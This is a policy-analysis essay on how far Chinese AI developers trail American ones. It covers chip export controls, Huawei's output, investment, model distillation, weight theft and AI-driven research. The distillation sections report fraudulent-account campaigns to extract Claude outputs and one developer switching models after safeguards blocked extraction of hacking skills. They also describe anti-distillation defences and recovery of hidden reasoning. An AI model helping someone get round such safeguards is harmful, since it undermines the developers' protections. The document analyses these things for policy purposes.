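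The formula also assumes that both sides use equally good algorithms and that the ratio stays fixed. If the follower's compute grows more slowly than the leader's, the follower will need more time to reach the leader's present level than the leader took to get there from the follower's present level. If the ratio is 16 and a Chinese developer's effective compute grows eightfold a year, the developer would need 16 months to reach today's American level, although the United States passed China's present level only 12 months ago.

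### Export controls and their gaps

The United States and the Netherlands have kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China since the first Trump administration. In 2022 the US government banned sales of the best AI chips to China, and in December 2024 it extended the ban to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that keep an AI chip supplied with data.

Companies found large gaps in these rules. After the 2022 ban, Nvidia slightly modified its chips to stay within the limits, and RAND says these versions enabled DeepSeek's rise. News of the memory ban leaked months in advance, and Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before it took effect.

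The largest failure of export controls happened in Taiwan in 2024, when the chipmaker TSMC produced about three million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for a Chinese company that was secretly buying them for Huawei. The dies cost Huawei roughly $500 million. RAND estimates that they gave China as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100s, while smuggled chips typically numbered in the tens of thousands. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's entire 2026 output will equal 880,000 H100s.

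China can also buy some American chips legally. In January 2026 the US government approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips. Astral Codex Ten associated such sales with a fall in the American advantage from tenfold to twofold, which would shorten the American lead by seven months on the formula above. But Beijing told its AI companies not to buy them, to protect Chinese chipmakers. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are made for games and design and fall just under the export limits.

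Smuggling continues on a smaller scale. One network relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth. Enforcement can work, though. When the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

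### Rented chips and the rules of late 2026

Chinese companies get more American computing power by renting it than by smuggling chips or buying them legally, according to 80,000 Hours. Tencent rents from Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with a finished model.

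By late November 2026, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting to Chinese companies. Ahmed cites reports that data centres in the region now have more capacity than they can rent out, and that Z.ai (Zhipu) has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. The unused capacity is the stronger evidence, since a company can delay a model for many reasons. It also gives the data centres' owners a motive to look for ways around the rules.

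The formula gives a rough upper limit on what enforcement can achieve. If China lost every American chip, it would have a third as much compute, and a ratio of 16 would become 48. That would add about five months to the lag. Real enforcement would add less, because the United States can close the rental market quickly and slow the arrival of new chips, but it can't take back the chips already in China.

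Five months would still be valuable when the whole lead is about seven. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress recommended closing the gaps in chip controls and tightening controls on chipmaking machines, to give the United States more time to manage AI that automates AI research. But in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Joachim Schaeffer separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from the United States, including smuggled compute. A lead that depends on cutting off U.S. sources lasts only while China's own capabilities remain weak.

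### What Huawei can make

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Since Nvidia's chips are also much faster, Huawei's output would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

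Much of that output depends on supplies that Huawei can't count on having again. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips by the memory they use:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity.
- 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling in 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026.

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative, but the stockpile is real and should run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

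Chinese memory production is growing fast, so memory will gradually stop being the main problem. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from about threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives a total advantage in computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM.

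Huawei's chips fall behind because its manufacturer, SMIC, has no access to the best lithography machines. TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area, and Epoch AI expects that difference to last through 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations found that the best American chips would go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times by 2027, and Epoch AI's figure for that year is 17.5. Both forecasts rely on the chip companies carrying out their published plans, so their agreement is only moderately reassuring.

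Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on some other measures. Its new chip may match Nvidia's in memory speed per dollar, and memory speed often matters more than calculation speed for answering users' questions. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models for users and are beginning to train them. A developer that serves its customers with Huawei chips can save its Nvidia chips for research, so domestic chips could help China at the frontier even if nobody trains a frontier model on them.

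Huawei also connects many more chips into one system, up to 8,192 in a product planned for late 2026, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Connections between distant chips are slower, so the benefit depends on software that keeps most traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

### The data centre at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates these limits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

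Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, an increase of about three-quarters. If the world record keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow more than fourfold in that time, and Horinger will fall from 7% of the record to about 3%. According to one report, the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, but Huawei has not confirmed this.

Horinger is only one site, built with Huawei's older Ascend chips, and Chinese developers also have Nvidia chips at home and abroad, so the site's 7% doesn't represent the whole country. It does show how far a company gets with Ascend chips alone, even with several billion dollars to spend.

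### Money

American companies are also spending far more. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projects capital investments of about $764 billion by five large American technology companies in 2026, 7.5 times the roughly $102 billion it projects for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

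The gap in private investment is larger, with $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, but these figures leave out much of the Chinese government's support. Some analysts expect the large Chinese companies to increase their investment by more than 80% in 2026, compared with about 76% for the American ones. Even if both groups kept growing at those rates, the ratio between their investments would hardly change before 2030.

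So China would have less compute even without export controls. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the compute shortage at Chinese AI companies, especially startups, to both the controls and a lack of capital. The controls make the shortage worse by forcing companies to buy weaker chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 gives about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as Huawei's best chip, if Huawei charges around $20,000. A country that spends 7.5 times as much on chips and gets 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar ends up with about 25 times as much compute.

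This arithmetic is crude, because capital investment also pays for buildings and power supplies, but it suggests where the ratio would settle under different policies. With free trade in chips, it would move towards 7.5. If Chinese companies could buy only Huawei's chips, it would move towards 25 or higher, because Huawei could not make enough for everyone.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

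Opponents of the controls say the restrictions give Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies that could have bought from Nvidia have to buy domestic chips, and those purchases fund the development of better ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell to China so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. His company would profit from the sales, but he could still be right about their effect.

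This argument is most convincing for software. Nvidia's chips are easier to use partly because the best AI developers have spent years finding faults that Nvidia then fixed. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind, but if Chinese developers have to use it, they will find its faults too. Epoch AI thinks they may also tell Huawei more about their models than secretive American companies tell Nvidia, which would help Huawei design its next chips.

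There are signs that this has begun. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips, and Ahmed reports that it is moving its software from Nvidia's system to CANN. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this and other claims about domestic hardware. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

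Epoch AI's production estimates don't support the executive's claim. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

The best reply to the critics is that Beijing has been reluctant to let its companies buy the H200. China was already protecting its chipmakers, so relaxing American controls would not necessarily bring Chinese customers back to Nvidia. Huawei is mainly short of memory and of machines to make denser chips, and extra customers can't quickly fix either shortage. American companies want more chips than they can get, so Nvidia can find other buyers for the chips it doesn't sell to China.

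The controls probably make China's chip industry better than it would otherwise be. But the industry started so far behind that most of the resulting harm to the United States should come after 2030, while the controls are already holding back Chinese developers.

### The next two or three years, and after 2030

Until about 2028, the ratio will depend mainly on China's access to American chips, because its own factories can't replace them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s in 2028. Huawei would produce the equivalent of about a million with Chinese memory. With g at 15, the formula gives a lag of about nine months if American chips flow freely and the ratio falls to 7.5. If China loses all of them and the ratio rises to 48, the lag is about 17 months. Copying would shorten either lag.

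These limits give China a reason to find other ways to improve its chips, and the most important ones become available around 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of computing circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to get more from SMIC's older machines. China can still import much of the equipment for a two-layer stack. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. The first AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to stack denser circuits in 2028.

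Epoch AI also worked through an optimistic case in which China devotes 18 times as much production capacity to HBM in 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. Nvidia would still produce about seven times as much as Huawei, even if Nvidia's output did not grow after 2028.

After that, forecasts are much less reliable. If China does make its own advanced chips in the 2030s, its electricity supply will matter more. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while the United States added 54, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. A one- or two-year slowdown that began in 2027 would end while the United States still had a large advantage in chips.

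## How followers catch up by using the leader's work

If American developers have 16 times as much compute as Chinese developers, that gap alone should put Chinese models about a year behind, but they have trailed by an average of seven months. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. Such a developer can invent better methods faster than the leaders do, copy methods the leaders have already found, or train its models on the output of the leaders' models.

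Using the leader's work narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than it helps the leader. If a new algorithm makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold.

### Inventing better methods

A developer that is short of chips has good reason to look for savings, and it can try riskier designs because testing them costs less when the training run is small. DeepSeek, for instance, reduced the memory a model needs while it runs. It also devised a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, that needs less compute.

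Ho nevertheless expects the leaders to invent faster, since they can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Some ideas also save a larger share of compute as models grow, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models and reasoning models. Ho concedes that they may not have needed all that compute, but their record is evidence against the idea that scarcity makes developers more inventive overall.

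### Copying methods

A follower saves effort just by knowing that something is possible. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. On one measure of accuracy, the team's model scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about half as much compute.

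Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Several developers produced their own within months of the release of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less compute. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

But leaders copy too. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after the announcement. American developers also read Chinese research, and staff move in both directions between rich and poor companies.

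A follower that learns a new method still has to train a model with it. If that takes three months, the leader gains another three months of progress. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't freed them from doing their own research.

One saving is available only to developers that wait. ChinaTalk points out that leading companies pay a premium for the newest training data and for the simulated environments in which models practise tasks. Months later, suppliers often sell the same material more widely and at much lower prices.

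### How quickly catching up gets cheaper

Analysts can estimate the combined effect of these routes by measuring catch-up algorithmic progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a rate of up to 60-fold a year, far above the threefold improvement in algorithms used earlier to illustrate the lag formula. A developer with a fixed budget of one-sixteenth of what the leader spent on a model could match that model after about eight months at the 60-fold rate, but would need about two and a half years at the threefold rate.

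A reader objected that the high estimate depends mainly on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe both companies used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The next developer to reach the same level with less compute then seems to have made a great advance, when it may only have avoided their waste. The reader expected that excluding those models would give a result similar to earlier, lower estimates. So a follower may be able to match a wasteful leader with far less compute, but would find an efficient leader much harder to match.

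### Why distillation costs less than reinforcement learning

Ho finds distillation the most convincing explanation of how developers with little compute stay close to the frontier. It saves them money on techniques related to reinforcement learning. According to the Hindustan Times, American companies now use more than half of their compute for these techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

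In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. If a model can solve a hard programming task only once in 100 tries, its developer has to pay for about 100 attempts to get one success for the model to learn from. A follower can instead ask the leader's finished model for a solution and train its own model to imitate it, without paying for the 99 failures. The leader's data centres also generate the solution, which leaves the follower's chips free for other uses.

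The Qwen3 Technical Report describes how much compute Alibaba saved by distilling its own models. A small model that learned from a larger one's feedback on its attempts scored 74.4% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, using about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning required. A small model trained only on the larger model's finished answers scored 55.0%. Because Alibaba owned both models, it could use internal information that customers don't get, so someone distilling Claude from outside might save less.

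*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes other ways a follower can use a stronger model. It can have the model write training problems, remove errors from data, or grade the answers of the follower's own model during reinforcement learning. Grading is especially useful for long tasks, whose results are harder to check. For example, it takes a capable model to judge whether a large program still works after being translated into another programming language.

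According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, much distillation is ordinary data processing of this kind, and its benefits vary greatly between skills. A developer gains most where it hasn't yet built its own training system. Developers still need reinforcement learning, but a model first trained on good solutions can solve more of the problems it then practises on, so it learns more from each round.

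### What smaller models learned from R1

The best public evidence on distillation comes from DeepSeek. It took smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and trained them on about 800,000 examples generated by R1. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME, MATH (an easier set of competition problems), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Active parameters are those a model uses to generate each word.

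| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled model | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Ho estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH.

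This is probably because MATH problems mostly require a method, which a model can learn from a modest number of examples. Science questions also require facts, and a small model can store fewer of them. OpenAI's "mini" models have the same weakness on knowledge questions. AIME problems require few facts but longer chains of reasoning, in which a single mistake can make the answer wrong.

An estimate based on MATH alone would therefore greatly exaggerate what distillation can do. Ho looked for evidence across a wider range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one reason. People comparing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, though other tests show a wider gap. From this patchy evidence, Ho guesses that distillation can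 reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold.

The table also shows that larger models learned more from R1's examples. Chip controls therefore make distillation less useful, because a developer without enough chips to train a large model gets less out of the same answers. The Institute for Progress gives this as one reason to tighten the controls. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, likewise says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that the result of distillation depends on both how many answers the follower obtains and how much compute it has.

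### How much Chinese developers have collected

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

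Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported far larger numbers, which add up to about 190 million exchanges for five developers.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
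| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April |

Even the February total was large for this purpose. CNAS cites an estimate that it was between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, while the worked examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 came to about 6.4 billion.

But not all of these exchanges went into training. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. More data also doesn't reliably produce a better model. Alibaba allegedly collected more than six times as much as Moonshot, yet at the start of September Moonshot's best model scored slightly higher on the ECI. Alibaba may not have finished using its data by then.

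To measure the benefit of distillation directly, someone would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outsider has the necessary data. Comparing Chinese and American models' skills doesn't show how much distillation helped. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding, perhaps because those skills are easy to distil or because Chinese developers concentrate on skills that customers will pay for.

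The developers appear to find the data valuable. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### Chinese denials and criticism

The director of the White House science office accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5 but gave no public proof. According to ignacyr in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that the two releases were only 37 days apart, too little time to train a leading model. This is a reasonable answer to the specific charge, but it doesn't rule out distillation from the older Claude Opus models, which Anthropic says were the developers' main targets.

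Other critics object to a double standard. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley also trained models on the output of OpenAI's models. The American company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and acknowledged this only after developers noticed. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The Cursor case differs importantly from distilling Claude, because Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to build on, whereas Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

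American law may not treat distillation as theft either. LawAI thinks a trade-secret claim would very probably fail, although using false identities to get access could be illegal.

Fudan's technical objection is more relevant to the size of the lead. A developer can't obtain an efficient model design by collecting another model's answers, and Chinese researchers have produced important designs of their own. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, partly agrees. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they stay close. Some Chinese researchers do worry about dependence. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan as saying that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

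### How many months distillation is worth

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of a 13-month lag, ChinaTalk reports. Under the lag formula, that corresponds to a fourfold saving in compute. The saving is uncertain, partly because the Institute relied on the R1 experiments, where the benefit depended heavily on the benchmark. A threefold saving would recover log 3 / log 16 of the lag, or about five months. A sixfold saving, in line with the Olmo 3 result, would recover more than eight.

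In August 2026, the Institute for Progress cited an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to an eight-month lead. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told the Hindustan Times that without distillation, a gap of three to six months could almost double. By these estimates, stopping distillation would roughly double the lead. They may all rest on the same few experiments, though, so their agreement isn't strong evidence.

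### The defences of autumn 2026

American companies spent the autumn trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to spot attempts to extract it. They also closed a loophole, found in August, that had exposed the reasoning to Chinese developers. Anthropic can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. It has also begun charging for requests that Claude refuses, which makes failed attempts expensive.

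Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning 54% of the time and now do so less than 1% of the time. Both companies are judging their own defences, and Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects. But Anthropic is paying for the new measures, which might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, or more than $3 billion a year at the August rate of $65 billion.

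Even a fall of that size might leave followers with a useful amount of data. Ten per cent of the 190 million exchanges in the September report would be 19 million, more than Anthropic complained about in February. One per cent would be 1.9 million, more than twice the number of examples of R1's output that DeepSeek used to train its small models. Without the full reasoning, though, each exchange should teach a follower less.

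Anthropic itself expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards" (quoted in ChinaTalk). Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. When the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, hiding the reasoning withholds most of what a follower wants. But when Claude writes software, customers need to see the code and most of Claude's actions. A follower can test the code and train on the examples that work. Coding is also the skill that helps most with building the next generation of AI models.

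Defences at one company may only move the problem to another. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. The Institute for Progress therefore wants industry-wide standards, and protection from antitrust law for companies that share information about distillation.

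A developer could stop most distillation by refusing to sell its best model. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. But a developer that withholds a model gives up the revenue it might earn. Toner warns that strict checks on other models would also block legitimate customers.

### Open-weight releases

Followers can start from a finished open-weight model instead of distilling it, or train other models on as much of its output as their own chips can produce. The leading American models are closed, so China doesn't get their capabilities directly from open-weight releases. But when one Chinese developer releases an open-weight model, all the others get whatever that model gained from distillation.

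American companies benefit as well. Cursor says only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into Moonshot's original model, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. The leaders can also study the designs of Chinese models, which makes it harder for a Chinese developer to build up a secret efficiency advantage.

The gap between open and closed models depends partly on which companies choose to publish their models. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next one closed, at least at first. DeepSeek's success with R1, by contrast, led Baidu to drop its commitment to closed models.

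### Theft of models and methods

A thief who stole a model's parameters would have the model itself, rather than the imperfect copy that distillation produces. Toner says a leading model's parameters probably fill a file of several terabytes, large enough to make theft difficult but not impossible. The thief would save months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, and could modify the model freely.

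A stolen model would erase the lead only until the leader built a better one. The thief would still have fewer chips for running the model and training its successor, so the gap could reopen. A renewed lead would be much less certain if the stolen model could do AI research by itself, and the Institute for Progress expects foreign governments to prioritize stealing such a model.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) found that leading companies could improve their security in many ways immediately, but that resisting sophisticated attackers would take large long-term investments. RAND grades security on five levels, and the top two are meant to withstand the hackers of leading states. The Institute says AI companies can't yet stop such attackers, and wants the government to build a data centre that meets one of the top two levels. It cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million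 for a small trial version and $277 million to $345 million for a larger one. These sums are small beside the billions that companies spend on data centres, but they would pay for a facility to run models securely, not to train them.

Methods are easier to steal, because the important idea may fit into a single sentence. Toner lists several recent thefts of AI secrets:

- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how it develops its technology.
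- In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential information from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips.
- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies.

The lag formula assumes that leader and follower have equally good algorithms. If leaks partly explain why this is true, better security could lengthen the American lead beyond what chips alone would provide. A developer that focused on preventing distillation but neglected to protect its internal messages might gain very little.

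### Whether a follower can overtake by copying

The Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may sometimes move faster than the boat but can't get ahead of it while holding the rope. A follower that only imitates a model has nothing left to imitate once it catches up. To go further, it has to do what the leader does, including expensive experiments and reinforcement learning on problems that no existing model can solve.

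AI Under Heaven draws a parallel with the Soviet Union, which copied American computer chips exactly and remained behind because the originals kept improving. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, similarly said in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original. The parallel is imperfect because Chinese developers also invent their own methods. The money and compute they save by copying can go toward that research, and Ho thinks a developer that has caught up is in a better position to overtake. A follower that caught up by copying and later obtained more chips could move ahead.

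In July 2026, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI researchers not to distil other companies' models, extending an earlier ban that had covered only closed ones. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap with the leaders, and that the company would struggle to truly surpass them that way. The Information reported a different motive, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House.

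The Communist Party has not told other developers to follow Zhang's example. On 1 August its theory magazine, *Qiushi*, defended distillation as a legitimate way to keep AI development open. Zhang acknowledged that the ban was causing ByteDance to fall behind. ByteDance can withstand this because it has other sources of revenue, but some Chinese rivals depend on selling AI and would lose customers if their models fell behind.

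## Whether AI that does AI research widens the lead

Copying keeps followers close to the leaders, but AI that helps build better AI could let the leaders widen their lead again. Leading companies already use AI agents for much of their research and engineering. If the agents speed up progress, the developer with the best models and the most chips may gain the most.

### How a small lead could grow by itself

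Suppose one developer is slightly ahead. Its best model makes its researchers more productive, so they find better training methods sooner. Those methods produce a better model, which speeds up the next round of research. A rival with a weaker model goes through the same cycle but gets less help each time.

A developer with more chips can also run more copies of its model, so it has more AI researchers as well as better ones. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of the leading American companies will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn that a small difference in technical skill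 between companies or countries could become a large difference in power.

This help is expensive. By late August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using about $600 worth of AI a day, up from almost nothing in February, according to an OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. Over 250 working days that comes to $150,000, about what a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns in a year. A developer short of chips would struggle to give its staff as much AI.

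### The same lead in months can hide a growing gap

Suppose the length of task a model can do, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. A six-month lead is then one and a half doublings, or a factor of about 2.8. If the leader's model can do 16-hour tasks, the follower's can do tasks of just under six hours. If the length doubles every two months instead, the same six-month lead is three doublings, or a factor of eight, and the follower's model can do only two-hour tasks.

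Faster progress also means the leader has to give up more capability if it pauses to give safety researchers a fixed number of months. If the length of tasks a model can do doubles every four months, six weeks without progress would leave the leader's model limited to tasks 23% shorter than it could otherwise have done. If the length doubles every two months, the tasks would be 41% shorter. But each month of pause would also delay more untested capability, so it may do more for safety.

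The gap depends on when the follower speeds up. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when AI doubles the leader's pace from 14 ECI points a year to 28. A year later, the gap would be as follows.

| When the follower's pace doubles | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap | Difference in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader's | 3.5 months | 3.5 months | 8 |
| Seven months after the leader's | 7 months | 7 months | 16 |
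| Never | 9.5 months | 19 months | 22 |

A follower that speeds up seven months after the leader stays seven months behind, even as the difference in ability doubles. If it never speeds up, it needs 19 months to reach the leader's current level. Analysts usually publish the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and that gap has grown by only two and a half months. A leader could therefore be pulling away quickly while the published lead hardly changes.

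### Why the loop may weaken

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas, just as human researchers do, which is why the AI Futures Project expects a thousandfold increase in research talent to speed up progress only 25-fold. Parrack also notes that running more research in parallel brings less than proportional gains. A shortage of compute for experiments would slow AI-driven research for everyone, but it would not help followers catch up, because they have even less compute.

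Returns may also diminish. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest by picking the fruit within easy reach. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested such agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. Six AI models started from a version that people had heavily optimized, and they made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, most of it on ideas that failed. The contest was a hard test because the easy improvements were gone, but leading companies have also been improving their own methods for years.

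Some improvements have a ceiling. If the code that runs on a chip is already 50% efficient, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up while AI works through the parts of research it is good at, then stalls on the rest. AI is likely to be good at the parts where a computer can check the result with little compute. For example, it might find a faster way to run a model long before it finds a better model design.

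Followers will also get good AI researchers of their own, only later. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model that can do research, every rival can run it, although a rival with fewer chips can run fewer copies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay between an improvement in a model and the faster research that results. Leaders can shorten this delay by using a new model internally before they sell it. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

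A follower that copies the leader's method may also gain less from it than the leader did, if the follower lacks the compute to use it at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 2.5 times as efficient each year for frontier models but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Progress can speed up without the loop being strong enough to keep it speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in the number of human researchers or in compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

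(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (better AI from more efficient algorithms) > 1

They estimate the return to research at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This means that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. In Epoch AI's data, doubling efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort again, so each point must make research about 15% more productive.

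Data on how much each point adds to research productivity are poor. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, while studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by less than half, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. To meet the threshold of 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold over the same 16 points.

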